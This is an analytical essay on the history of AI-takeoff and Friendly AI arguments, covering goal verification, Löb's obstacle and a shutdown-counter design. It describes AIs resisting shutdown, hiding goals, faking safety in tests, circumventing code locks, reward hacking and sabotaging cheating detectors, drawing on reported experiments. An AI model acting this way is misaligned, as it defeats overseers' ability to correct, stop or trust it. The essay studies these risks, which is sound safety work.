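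Yudkowsky did not think the argument needed a takeoff within days. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, a list of his positions from the end of the debate, he expected growth to look fast by human standards but wrote that a takeoff lasting two years "will still carry the weight of the argument". One commenter objected that if people noticed the AI after one year, they might have another year to destroy it. A reply addressed to Hanson argued that a project could keep a secret for two years. That is possible for a small team, but the argument then depends more on secrecy and less on speed.

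The available evidence on how much AI speeds up AI research doesn't settle the value of *k*. In May 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, a system in which its Gemini models write and test programs, had made one routine in Gemini's own training 23% faster. This cut total training time by 1%, so the feedback loop existed but was weak. In July 2025 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, published a randomised trial in which 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI tools, although they believed the tools had saved them time. They were working on open-source software rather than AI research. Both results are more than a year old and are weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

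*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* starts from the premise that people increasingly use AI for AI research. But we can't tell from wide use how much faster the research goes. An AI that writes code a hundred times faster than a person may speed up research only a little if every new model still needs months of training on scarce chips.

In *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, the physicist Michael Nielsen considers what probability a reasonable person could give to each step of the argument for a Singularity. He gives a range of 0.1 to 0.9 for the chance that a human-level AI could rapidly bootstrap itself. This range still seems about right. It does not support Goertzel's judgment of "highly likely", but even 0.1 is high enough to justify precautions.

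### Why intelligence might not bring good goals

As a teenager, Yudkowsky assumed that a superintelligence would be moral. He later changed his mind and came to believe premise 2. Yudkowsky (2006), a draft chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, asks readers to picture a map of all possible minds. Humans fill one tiny circle, because we all share nearly the same brain design. The rest of the map is so large that two AI designs might have less in common than a person has with a petunia. Our intuitions about what a clever being would want come from dealing with other people, so they are a poor guide to what minds outside that circle would want.

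He compares the usual mistake to the covers of old science fiction magazines, on which giant insects carried off women in torn dresses. The artists never asked why an insect would find a woman attractive. People make a similar mistake when they ignore a superintelligence's motives and expect it to cure cancer, or to attack us, simply because it could.

Nick Bostrom's 2003 paper *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* gave what became the standard example, a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Bostrom expected a superintelligence to be better than people at moral reasoning, to the extent that ethics can be worked out by thinking, but it could know what is right and still make paperclips.

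*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* includes an argument that such a machine is possible. Suppose a system can answer the purely factual question of how many paperclips would exist after each possible action. Connecting it to motors so that it always carries out the action with the highest number would produce a machine that pursues paperclips. Better answers would make it more effective at this, and nothing in its design would require it to have any other goal.

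This argument shows that intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals, but it doesn't show that bad goals are likely. Goertzel found it reasonably plausible that a mind picked at random would be unfriendly to humans, though he wasn't convinced. He thought enough real-world intelligence might bring a sense of connectedness that discourages an AI from crushing other beings. He offered no evidence for this and said he was no more certain of it than of its opposite.

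A more practical objection is that engineers don't pick minds at random. They choose what to build and test, and modern AI models learn from vast amounts of human writing, so they start out much closer to human ideas than most of the possible minds on Yudkowsky's map. Yudkowsky answered in 2006 that researchers might assemble algorithms into a working system without understanding how the whole works, then believe it is friendly because they want it to be. This warning still applies, because today's developers only partly understand their models.

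Goertzel and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how accurately an AI would have to learn human values. Yudkowsky thought they are too complicated to compress into an instruction such as "make people happy", and that an AI that got only part of them right could still produce a terrible result. Goertzel doubted that human values are so fragile, since they have changed repeatedly and already take many forms. But all those changes took place among humans, who went on needing food, company and freedom, so we can't learn from them how much could go wrong if something without those needs changed our values.

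Hibbard agreed with SIAI that somebody had to give an AI good goals, though he disagreed with it about almost everything else. He wrote that "Values and intelligence are independent," and wanted to train AIs to value human happiness, which they would recognise from people's faces, voices and body language.

*Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) argues that an AI could be dangerous without hating anyone, because humans need scarce resources and the AI may have other uses for them. If it could harvest all the available energy for its own goals, we would probably not survive, even if killing us was not one of those goals. The paper dismisses the "robot rebellion" as science fiction.

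### Why a capable AI would keep the goals it had

Bostrom's argument for premise 3 uses the same reasoning as the example of the seed AI that resists switching from green cars to red. The AI judges every option, including changing its goals, by the goals it has now. Yudkowsky and colleagues illustrate this with Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, because he doesn't want people to die.

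Premise 3 makes the project possible, because a Friendly AI would try to stay Friendly while it rewrote itself. But an AI with bad goals would have the same reason to keep them, so its developers must get the goals right before it can improve itself.

Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, extended the argument from goals to several other kinds of behaviour. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, uses the word "drives" for tendencies that will be present in sufficiently advanced AIs "unless explicitly counteracted". The example in a talk he gave in 2008, which Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, published as a transcript, is a robot that only wants to win at chess. If it can reason about the effects of its actions, several others become useful to it:

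- It would improve its own software, because a better program plays better chess from then on.
- It would study itself and state its goals explicitly, because a careless change could damage them for good.
- It would resist being switched off, since a robot that is off wins no games.
- It would acquire matter, energy and computing time, because these help with almost any goal.

Omohundro thought forbidding self-improvement was hopeless. If programmers locked the AI out of its own code, it would treat the lock as a problem to solve. If they made it feel revulsion at changing itself, it might build another system to do the work, or add a new layer on top of its existing software and change that layer instead.

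He listed three exceptions to the rule that an AI will preserve its goals. A goal might refer to the AI's own goal system, so that the best way to achieve the goal is to overwrite it. Storing the goals might take up so much memory that the AI deletes parts it never expects to use. Or the AI might add a desire for revenge and show its rivals that it has done so, because a believable threat would deter them from attacking. He thought the first two were unlikely in practice and found the third, which he credited to Carl Shulman, more interesting.

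The argument persuaded at least one of Yudkowsky's opponents, the economist Bryan Caplan. In an exchange published by Econlib (2016), Caplan answered only "Agree" to Yudkowsky's claim that a paperclip maximiser would want to improve itself, gain resources and convince its programmers that it was friendly.

But the premise assumes an AI with clear goals that it pursues consistently. Bostrom acknowledged that the reasoning need not apply to many people, because they have no single top goal, only competing desires that change with their situation. He recommended giving a superintelligence one clearly identified top goal so that the reasoning would apply to it. Developers of modern AI models have not done this, and a model's behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers, none of which is labelled as its goal.

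Omohundro answered that inconsistent systems tend to become consistent because inconsistency wastes resources. Suppose an agent would rather be in Memphis than New York, in New York than Chicago, and in Chicago than Memphis. It could travel in circles forever, paying for every trip and gaining nothing. Competitors can exploit such an agent, and an AI that examined itself would have a reason to remove the flaw. A theorem in economics shows that an agent that can't be exploited this way acts as if it were maximising the expected value of *some* function.

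The theorem does not determine which utility function an AI has. A robot that prefers to stop playing chess whenever someone asks it to could be consistent. Avoiding circular preferences therefore doesn't by itself lead an AI to protect itself or seek resources. Those behaviors follow if the AI cares about results in the outside world, over a long period, and about little else. Some AIs may be like that, especially if developers train them to complete long tasks regardless of the consequences.

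The premise is only that an AI would want to keep its goals. It might still damage them by mistake. Yudkowsky and colleagues thought an AI might need to make a million changes to its code, one after another. If each change had a one-in-a-million chance of corrupting its goals, they would have only about a 37% chance of surviving all the changes. To raise that to 99%, the chance of corruption per change would have to be about one in a hundred million.

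In *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky predicts that, by default, researchers with shallow insights will build an AI that improves itself haphazardly, and its values will drift. Once the AI becomes competent enough to make only changes that preserve its goals, the drifted values will stay fixed forever. If this is right, giving the AI good goals at the start is not enough, because the most dangerous period is when it can rewrite itself but cannot yet do so reliably.

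### Failure without a second attempt

Engineers usually improve their designs by finding out what goes wrong. *Creating Friendly AI* told designers to assume that they would not be able to do this, because a single unrecoverable error before the AI surpassed humans would be enough. The rule comes from two tables of assumptions, including these:

| Unsafe to rely on | What to design for |
|---|---|
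| An AI needs near-human intelligence before it can take off | A self-modifying program without general intelligence can start the process |
| Takeoff lasts months or years | It lasts weeks or hours |
| An AI needs people in order to survive | It has its own advanced nanotechnology |
| Someone can always pull the plug on the first version | There must be no unrecoverable errors |
| People can observe what the AI is thinking | The AI could probably hide unFriendly thoughts |
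| With many AIs, a majority would have to agree to do serious harm | One unFriendly AI among millions can do severe damage |
| The programmers understand the problem completely | They make fundamental philosophical errors |

The right-hand column lists conditions the design has to withstand, like the heavy trucks in Yudkowsky's toll-bridge example, rather than a forecast. If each of the seven had a 50% chance of holding and they were independent, the chance that all of them held would be less than 1%. They aren't independent, since an AI with advanced nanotechnology would hardly need people, but all seven together are still much less likely than any one alone. Yudkowsky warned that engineering assumptions can be so conservative that they make the problem impossible.

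He wanted to prepare for unlikely cases because the stakes were so large. A bad traffic-control AI could endanger a few million people, while a superintelligence could affect billions. By simple arithmetic, a 0.1% chance of the superintelligence should count as much as the certainty of the traffic controller. He didn't want to apply this calculation strictly, but thought designers should consider the stakes as well as the odds.

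People might not be able to repair the first failure. Bostrom thought it quite possible that the first superintelligence would have no rival and could block any attempt to stop it. Yudkowsky and colleagues argued that an unsafe AI might imitate a safe one until it was powerful, because people would destroy it if they discovered the danger before then. Passing a test would then be weak evidence of safety, since safe and unsafe AIs would both pass.

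Yudkowsky thought that AI researchers had never taken this possibility seriously. His example was EURISKO, Lenat's program from the early 1980s that revised its own rules. Nobody had run anything like it before, so there was a theoretical chance that it would take off when Lenat switched it on. The only safeguard was that a takeoff happened to be impossible. Yudkowsky conceded that the risk was tiny, but as far as he knew, nobody had considered it.

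Yudkowsky contrasted this with the Manhattan Project, whose physicists considered whether an atomic bomb might set fire to the atmosphere. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller wrote up the calculations in a 1946 report and found no plausible way for the reaction to keep going. Yudkowsky says that before the first test the probability of igniting the atmosphere was "allegedly set at three in one million".

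That figure is doubtful. It seems to come from a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, based on an interview with the physicist Arthur Compton. In Buck's account, three in a million was the largest risk Compton would accept, and the calculated risk was slightly lower. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, maintained that there was never a real chance of igniting the atmosphere. The number is therefore better evidence of the risk Compton was reportedly willing to accept than of the actual risk.

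The comparison doesn't depend on the exact risk. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, even a risk of three in a million amounts to an expected loss of about 7,000 lives, which is enough to justify a report. The physicists could calculate how much energy burning nitrogen would release and how quickly it would lose that energy. The greater difficulty is that Lenat had no comparable theory of self-improvement, and there still isn't one. It is reasonable to advise AI researchers to do what the physicists did, but they may not be able to without such a theory.

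Goertzel proposed learning from weak systems instead. He wanted to build artificial toddlers, video game characters, robot maids and helpers for scientists, and to study their ethics as well as their intelligence. Once researchers had a theory based on these experiments, humanity could decide whether to create something more powerful, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to watch over dangerous technology. He worried more that malicious people would misuse the early systems than that one of them would suddenly become far more intelligent.

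He also pointed out that people die every day of diseases that advanced AI might cure, and suggested that those who refuse to build it are "killing my grandma". Bostrom accepted premises much like SIAI's, but in 2003 he still thought people should develop superintelligence with great care but as soon as possible, since it could protect them from other dangers such as nanotechnological weapons. The four premises therefore don't settle how long to wait, which also depends on what else may go wrong in the meantime and how much safer the extra time would make the AI.

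### What gradual progress changes

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, restated the case in September 2025 in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. By then developers were training large AI models rather than writing seed AIs by hand. The book argues that this worsens the problem in premise 2, because nobody can choose exactly which goals the training produces. Its version of premise 4 no longer needs a takeoff within days. It holds that developers can test an AI only while it is too weak to overpower them, but their methods have to work on the first one that is strong enough to do so. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but can't bring back for repairs.

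Critics, including the philosopher William MacAskill and the magazine editor Clara Collier, replied that the book still relies on a sharp jump in ability and does little to show that one will happen. If each AI is only slightly more capable than the last, what people learn from one should mostly apply to the next. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes the same hope that in a slow takeoff, people could test AIs slightly below human level and get governments involved, so they wouldn't have to get everything right ahead of time. It adds that such a takeoff would be muddled and hard to control. A textbook from CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, also links a fast takeoff to the idea of having only one chance.

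Years of gradual deployment weaken the argument. People have had plenty of warning that AI is becoming powerful, contrary to the words "with little warning" in premise 1. They have also seen many AI systems fail and have corrected them, so not every failure is final. The rule that programmers must settle a system's goals before it first runs is too strict for such systems.

However, gradual progress doesn't remove the last step. An AI that can't do lasting harm may behave well because its goals are good, or only because it lacks the opportunity to do otherwise. Smaller steps help only if people use the time between them to find out which. With *k* = 1.5 and new versions every three months, the AI in the earlier example improves by 25% in the first round and more than fivefold in the twelfth, so what people learn from one version might soon be a poor guide to the next.

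## What verifying an AI's goals would require

Developers who promise to verify an AI's goals before it starts improving itself could mean any of three things:

- The AI behaves well in tests.
- The AI's design allows it to find and correct mistakes in its goals, including mistakes its programmers made.
- Somebody has proved that the AI will keep its goals through every change it makes to itself.

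An AI can meet one of these standards and fail the others. It might provably never give up the goal of making paperclips, or it might pass every test because it knows what the testers want. In 2001 Yudkowsky relied mostly on design, and a few years later he was asking for proof. The companies that build today's leading AI models rely mostly on tests.

### What tests can show

Developers learn more when an AI fails a test, which reveals a real fault, than when it passes. If a system passes *n* independent tests in a row, they can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*, or about one in 1,000 after 3,000 tests. But this holds only if the tests are a fair sample of the situations the system will face later. Nobody can safely test an AI in the situation that worried Yudkowsky most, in which it has become too powerful for people to stop.

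Yudkowsky liked to illustrate the problem with a story, which he admits may be apocryphal, about a neural network that learned to pick out photographs of camouflaged tanks. It seemed to work until somebody noticed that the photographers had taken all the tank pictures on cloudy days, and the network had learned to recognise the weather instead. Colin Allen, who wrote a reply to Yudkowsky's 2012 chapter on Friendly AI, had first heard the story more than 25 years earlier and thought it hardly enlightening. He argued that engineering always involves cycles of testing and refinement, and that a general warning about new conditions is no help in deciding where to begin. His complaint is fair, but engineers can learn from failed tests only if people survive the failures.

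*Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, by Yampolskiy and Fox, describes another weakness in tests of an AI's morals. A machine could pass by correctly predicting how people would answer moral questions, as a competent swindler could. This would show that it knows what people think is right, but not that it will act accordingly.

### A design that accepts correction

Yudkowsky expected programmers to make mistakes, so his 2001 design focused on Friendship structure, which was meant to make an AI want to learn what is right. He illustrated why structure matters with four imaginary conversations. In each, a programmer tells an AI to love its mommy and daddy, and the AI concludes that it should turn the universe into copies of the programmer.

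In the first conversation, the AI refuses to let the programmer correct its goal, because a different goal would lead to fewer copies. The programmer then tries adding a higher goal of making him satisfied with the AI's goals, and the AI offers to rewire his brain to satisfy him. A better design accepts the correction at once, but by then the AI has already transformed the Midwest. In the last conversation, the AI remembers having misunderstood goals before, so it asks him first.

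The AI in the last conversation relies partly on external reference semantics. It treats what its programmers tell it as evidence about the right goal, which exists outside the AI. Its current description of that goal may be wrong, just as an astronomer's description of a planet may be wrong.

Yudkowsky works through an example. The AI thinks there is a 90% chance that some action X is Friendly, and it also has estimates of how often the programmer comments and makes mistakes. Out of 100,000 possible cases, it expects the following:

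| | Programmer calls X Friendly | Programmer calls X unFriendly | Programmer doesn't comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| X is Friendly | 72,000 | 9 | 17,991 |
| X is unFriendly | 100 | 9,000 | 900 |
| Chance that X is Friendly, given the comment | 99.86% | 0.1% | 95.24% |

A single objection from the programmer lowers the AI's confidence in X from 90% to 0.1%. Silence raises it slightly, because the programmer is more likely to speak up if X is bad.

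The AI also has a reason to keep listening to its programmers. Suppose a plan has a 90% chance of fitting the AI's current description of Friendliness, and the description has a 90% chance of being right. The plan then has an 81% chance of being Friendly. If the AI cut itself off from its programmers, it would lose its best way of finding errors in the description. Later researchers used a similar uncertainty in the off-switch game, a mathematical model of a machine that people may want to turn off.

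This depends on how reliable the AI thinks its programmers are. In the example, they wrongly object to only one Friendly action in 10,000. If the AI thought they wrongly objected to one in ten, the same objection would leave it thinking the action had a 50% chance of being Friendly. It believes they are reliable partly because they told it so, and Yudkowsky admits that this circularity is "not fatal, but is both irreducible and real".

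He also admitted that external reference semantics wasn't enough. If programmers set it up carelessly, the AI might pursue whatever signal raises its estimates, such as a typed message of approval. Once the AI could predict everything the programmers might say, their actual statements would give it almost no new information. The flaw might also lie in the structure of the goal system, which the AI would have no way of doubting.

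Yudkowsky's remedy was causal validity semantics. The AI would treat its code as the result of its programmers' intentions and look for errors made in carrying them out. If a programmer types "You have been Fierndly", the AI should work out what she meant. If its goal system is badly designed, it should likewise work out what the programmers intended and accept a repair. He had reached this conclusion only around April 2001 and called it very tentative.

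### Wisdom tournaments and when to stop

A designer can test only for problems he has thought of. Yudkowsky wanted an AI that could also cope with a surprise that overturned its whole philosophy. He had been through several such surprises and was still an altruist, so he thought an AI should be able to do at least as well.

Yudkowsky proposed "wisdom tournaments", in which the AI works out how it would have behaved without some of its knowledge or safeguards. The imagined version might run on faulty hardware, believe false information, face tempting arguments that the end justifies the means, and have an instinct to kill. If the imagined version goes wrong, the AI has to find a general method that would have saved it and that it could plausibly have had at the time, without hindsight.

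Running a murderous copy of an AI to see what happens is dangerous, and Yudkowsky wasn't sure how to avoid the danger. His best idea was for the AI to imagine the copy, or "shadowself", so that it could read the copy's every thought and stop any attempt to break out. The AI would have one set of safeguards for problems twice as bad as anyone expected, and a stronger set for problems ten times as bad. If the weaker set ever failed, he thought the programmers should give up on wisdom tournaments, perhaps permanently.

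These tournaments might make a well-meaning AI wiser, but they are poor evidence that its goals are good. The AI runs the simulation and reports the result, so an AI with bad goals could falsely report that it had won.

Yudkowsky's rule for when to stop checking was also hard to apply. He described a point of "absolute supersaturation" at which the programmers can do nothing more to significantly improve the chance of Friendliness, and no feasible test is likely to find a remaining catastrophic error. The fewer good ideas a team has, the sooner it could satisfy this rule.

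At this stage, he would accept an AI that was not certain to be safe if its chance of going wrong was no greater than that of a human who had become superintelligent. He would also accept a greater chance if the extra safety from waiting was small compared with the extra risk of a nanotechnological war or some other disaster in the meantime. This standard sounds more practical than certainty, but applying it would require estimates of those risks.

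### What the AI was supposed to want

In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, Hibbard (2003) objected that SIAI's guidelines set no rigorous standards for several important terms. The AI was supposed to correct "mistaken" goals and prefer what was "valid" and "good", but the programmers or the AI would decide what these words meant. Hibbard feared that wealthy organisations would choose meanings that suited them, which was one of his reasons for wanting regulation.

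In a section called "The Actual Definition of Friendliness", *Creating Friendly AI* divides a human mind into features that almost everybody shares, abilities that vary along a bell curve, and personal beliefs and memories. The AI was to leave out the personal part and combine the rest across all of humanity. Yudkowsky expected selfish desires to largely cancel out, because each person favours someone different, and altruistic desires to add up.

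Hibbard replied that only a superintelligence could know people well enough to do this, so the definition could not guide the AI while it was still developing. This is a serious problem for verification, because the programmers would have to check the AI against a standard that only the finished AI could work out.

Making an AI's goals easier to verify can make them harder to correct. If the programmers write down a precise goal, they can check the AI against it, but an AI that takes the goal as final will resist correction. If they leave the goal open, as external reference semantics does, the AI can accept correction, but the programmers have less to check it against.

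Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, tried to define the goal by a procedure. His example is Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, although the diamond is in box B. If Fred knew where it was, he would ask for box B, so Yudkowsky says that Fred's *volition* is for box B. The AI was to do something like this for all of humanity. It would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be, and had grown up together for longer. It would then act only where their wishes agreed. Yudkowsky named three quantities that should make it cautious:

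- spread, which is how unpredictable somebody's volition is
- muddle, which is how far it contradicts itself
- distance, which is how hard it would be to explain to the person as they are now

Yudkowsky wanted a prediction that people would regret something to count for more than a prediction that they would like it. If people's wishes were too unpredictable and contradictory, a young AI was not to guess. It could call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down. He also considered letting a person, the Last Judge, veto the outcome.

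Hibbard (2005) agreed in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* that this was an improvement, because it removed the reliance on undefined words such as "valid" and "good". He still thought that people's wishes probably wouldn't converge, and that Yudkowsky hadn't said what values would guide the AI while it was learning to predict those wishes.

Hibbard conceded slightly too much, because the new theory replaced "good" with a procedure that nobody could yet write down. Yudkowsky called the central step "something complicated" and described his three quantities as ad hoc. He also pointed out that giving a process the right name doesn't make it work. For example, a programmer could give that name to a process that models a person named Fred as a potted plant and infers his wishes from the movement of his leaves.

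Yudkowsky and Hibbard also disagreed about how an AI would acquire a goal. Yudkowsky warned that an AI trained to make people smile might cover the solar system with tiny smiley faces. Hibbard replied that a superintelligence could surely tell a person from a drawing. It probably could, but it might know what people wanted and still pursue the goal it had, like Bostrom's paperclip maker.

### Why a billion changes seemed to require proof

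A well-chosen goal is no use if it doesn't survive. Yudkowsky and colleagues' figures for a million changes come from a simple formula. If each change has an independent probability *p* of damaging an AI's goals, the goals survive *n* changes with probability

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

For a billion changes, this gives:

| Chance of damage per change | Chance that the goals survive |
|---|---|
| one in a million | practically zero |
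| one in a billion | 37% |
| one in 10 billion | 90% |
| one in 100 billion | 99% |

A 99% chance of survival requires *p* to be about 10⁻¹¹. Developers could not establish this by testing, because the 3/*n* rule would require about 300 billion trials without a failure. At one trial per second, that would take about 9,500 years.

Yudkowsky therefore turned to mathematical proof. His 2006 chapter compares self-improvement to the design of a computer chip with 155 million transistors, which the manufacturer can't repair after sale. Engineers use computers to check formal proofs that such a chip is correct. If the checking is sound, a proof with ten billion steps is as reliable as one with ten. Yampolskiy and Fox likewise called for AIs with human-friendly values "that they provably retain, even under recursive self-improvement".

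He wanted a proof of what the AI is trying to do. Someone who read the program of Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, could have seen that it was searching for winning positions, though nobody could have proved in advance that it would win. Similarly, a proof might show that an AI will keep trying to help people, without showing that it will succeed or that its idea of help is right.

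The formula relies on an independence assumption that may be wrong in several ways. The AI might become more careful as it improves. If the first change has a 1% chance of causing damage and each later change has half the chance of the one before, the total risk stays below 2%, however many changes follow. The AI might also repair damage. If it keeps a protected copy of its goals and catches all but one error in 100,000, a risk of one in a million per change falls to one in 100 billion. This works only if the damage doesn't also affect the part that makes repairs.

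Errors can also have a common cause. Suppose that an AI checks all its changes by one method, which has a 1% chance of containing a fatal flaw and is otherwise perfect. Its goals have at least a 99% chance of surviving, whether it makes ten changes or a billion. Formal proof is similar because nearly all the remaining risk is in the assumptions behind it. Yudkowsky's argument is therefore best understood as advice to avoid methods that add a new risk with every change. It doesn't imply that goals will be lost or that proof is the only way to keep them.

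### A machine that waits for proof

In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a self-improving machine based on proof, which he called a Gödel machine after the logician Kurt Gödel. It has a program that solves problems and another that searches through possible proofs. It begins with axioms that describe its hardware, its code, the information it has about the world, and a formula that assigns a value to each outcome.

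The machine may rewrite any part of itself, including the search program, but only after finding a proof that rewriting now is worth more than continuing to search. Continuing to search might turn up a better change, so the machine doesn't simply accept the first small improvement. If its axioms are true, it never makes a change that is bad by its own formula.

Such a machine might wait a very long time for a proof, because programmers can seldom prove that a new learning method will work and usually have to try it to find out. The formula could also be a terrible one, and the machine would still pursue it.

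In 2004 Yudkowsky thought that keeping a goal fixed through self-modification was "relatively straightforward from a theoretical standpoint". Hibbard warned the next year that Gödel's incompleteness theorem might be an obstacle, because any consistent formal system of the relevant kind has truths it cannot prove. He also cited Roger Penrose's argument, which most logicians reject, that a machine based on such a system must be less capable than a human. An AI doesn't need to prove every truth, but a theorem closely related to Gödel's did turn out to be a problem.

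*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studies AIs that approve the construction of very similar AIs, which approve others in turn, like a repeating pattern of tiles. Suppose an AI acts only when it can prove the action is safe, and it tries to build a cleverer successor that follows the same rule. It can't predict everything the successor will do, or it wouldn't need the successor. Instead, it has to reason more generally that the successor's actions will be safe because the successor will act only when it has proved the action safe.

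To reach that conclusion, the AI must assume that whatever its system of proof can prove is true. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 rules this out. Call the system T, and let *C* be any claim, such as "this action is safe". Using a method of Gödel's, one can construct a sentence *S* that means "If T can prove *S*, then *C* is true." The argument then runs as follows:

1. Suppose T can prove *S*. It can also prove that it has done so, because checking a proof is mechanical. From these two facts, it can prove *C*. T can follow this reasoning itself, so it can prove "If T can prove *S*, then T can prove *C*."
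2. Now suppose T can also prove "If T can prove *C*, then *C* is true." This is what it means for T to trust itself about *C*.
3. Together, these give "If T can prove *S*, then *C* is true." But that is *S*, so T has just proved *S*.
4. By step 1, T can therefore prove *C*.

The argument requires no evidence for *C*, so it would work for a false claim too. If T could prove, for every claim, that the claim is true if T proves it, then T could also prove that 2 + 2 = 5, and its proofs of safety would be worthless. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) describes a proof system as unable to trust itself "except when it already knows the answer".

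An AI can trust a successor that uses a weaker system of proof, but that successor can trust only a still weaker one, so each generation can prove less than the last. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two ways to construct an endless series of AIs whose powers of proof never fall below a chosen level. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests avoiding this problem by letting the successor think but not act. For an AI that modifies itself, this could mean limiting which parts of its code it may rewrite.

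The obstacle may also disappear if the AI doesn't demand certainty. According to *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), Stuart Armstrong pointed out that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents who reason with probabilities, but he didn't show that such agents would keep their properties. The paper sketches some basic results of this kind for idealised agents that maximise expected utility. The survival formula also applies again to an AI that accepts a small probability of error, unless its errors are rare enough or share a cause.

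### Checking each successor instead

In a 2010 online discussion, one participant asked why anybody wanted an AI to rewrite itself. The participant suggested that people could build an AI that was unable to change its own code, prove that it was friendly, and switch it on. When they wanted something better, they could ask the AI to design a successor and check that in the same way before switching it on. This way, they would never have to prove anything about a program that changes itself.

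Others repeated Omohundro's argument that an AI could get round a ban on changing its code, for example by learning new methods and storing them as data. They also expected each successor to be harder to understand than the last. By Rice's theorem, no general method can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property.

The participant answered that the AI would have to supply the proof along with its successor's design, and people would only have to check it. If the AI couldn't do so, they would not switch the successor on. This is a good answer to Rice's theorem, which doesn't prevent people from accepting only programs that come with proofs. It also avoids the obstacle from Löb's theorem, since the AI never has to approve its successor on its own authority.

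The strongest reply was that people must already trust the first AI. It might escape or act on bad goals while they wait for the design it produces, and they still need the right definition of "friendly" to know what the proof should show. The participant's plan therefore still requires people to verify the first system's goals, but it makes the job easier because they verify one fixed program at a time. Its main drawback is delay, which matters if competitors don't wait.

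Today's developers follow part of this plan. They usually freeze a model's weights before releasing it, then train and check the next model separately. But they check models by testing them, because nobody knows how to prove that a large trained model is friendly.

### Looking for goals in trained models

A proof about an AI's goals has to start from a statement of what they are. Nobody writes that statement into a trained model, so researchers have to infer its goals from its behaviour, training data or internal activity.

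In March 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic reported an experiment in which they gave a model a hidden objective. They trained it to seek high scores by exploiting supposed quirks in the system that scored its answers, such as higher scores for recipes containing chocolate. They then trained it not to admit this. Four teams tried to discover what was wrong with the model. Three could examine its weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only use the model from outside and did not find it.

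This was encouraging for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, although the successful teams also relied on the training data and on ordinary questioning. They also knew there was something to find. A team that searches a new model and finds nothing can't easily tell whether the model has no hidden goal or the search missed one.

Models may also notice when somebody is testing them. Joe Needham and colleagues showed several leading 2025 models a mix of test material and real conversations. Given one example of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. That is far better than guessing, and more capable models may well do better.

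The 3/*n* rule assumes that tests are a fair sample of later situations, and that assumption fails if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. In September 2025 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes remarked that it seemed to be in a test. When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with recognising tests, the model misbehaved more often in some of them, so some of its good behaviour had apparently depended on detecting signs of a test.

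Training can produce goals that nobody intended. In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues, also at Anthropic, gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks where cheating earned a reward. The model learned to cheat and also began doing other harmful things they hadn't trained it to do. When they asked it to work on a program for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the work about 12% of the time.

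The researchers then gave the model ordinary safety training based on conversations. It behaved well in tests that resembled those conversations, but still misbehaved in some tasks where it had to act on its own. They had more success when they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable. It still cheated, but the other harmful behaviour mostly did not appear.

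## Controlled ascent: pausing self-improvement until people have checked it

Controlled ascent was Yudkowsky's plan for an AI that became able to take off before its programmers had finished checking its goals. *Creating Friendly AI* describes the plan in unusual detail, including the numerical thresholds at which the AI should stop.

### The improvements counter

The simplest version is ordinary code that the AI doesn't have to understand. Yudkowsky imagined adding it to a primitive self-improving program like EURISKO. An "improvements counter" goes up by one whenever the program creates or refines a rule of thumb, successfully adjusts a setting or makes a discovery. The counter normally goes up by about 1,000 a day.

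His first idea was to page the programmers and shut the program down if it made 50,000 improvements within 24 hours. But a program that made 49,000 every day would never trigger this, however much it changed over a month. He found it more interesting to count the improvements that nobody has validated. To validate them, a programmer flips a switch to confirm that people have been watching and that the program still looked fine as of, say, half an hour ago. Everything up to that moment then drops out of the count. If nobody flips the switch, the count keeps rising:

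| Unvalidated improvements | What happens |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | The programmers get an early alert |
| 50,000 | The program stops improving itself but keeps running |
| 51,000 | The program saves its state and shuts down |
| 51,050 | A separate emergency routine shuts it down |

He moved the shutdown to 51,000 because shutting down seemed too extreme as a first response. The gap also leaves room for automatic learning processes, which might add some improvements after the deliberate ones have stopped. The last row is for a somewhat more advanced AI whose own goals include the two earlier stops. The emergency routine is there in case the AI doesn't act on them.

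Suppose the programmers validate everything and then all go on holiday for two weeks. At the normal rate, the program makes 14,000 improvements before they return. They get an alert on the tenth day, but the program carries on, and would do so for 50 days.

Suppose the program starts making 10,000 improvements an hour while nobody is there. The alert goes out after one hour, and self-improvement stops after five hours. If improvements continue at the same rate, the program shuts down six minutes later. If the shutdown also fails, the emergency routine acts after another 18 seconds. Programmers who are present and see no reason to slow down can keep flipping the switch to let the program run at full speed.

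The program has to check the count at every improvement, because a fast machine can make many improvements in an hour. For example, if the count were 49,000 at one hourly check and then doubled every five minutes, it would double 12 times and pass 200 million by the next check. Checking every time takes almost no computation, since the computer only has to add one and compare two numbers.

Yudkowsky expected almost every alert to be a false alarm, but he thought programmers would want to be present for any steep change, even a harmless one. They could also use the stop to hold the program still while they made a complicated set of changes. He recommended the counter for every recursively self-improving system, however primitive.

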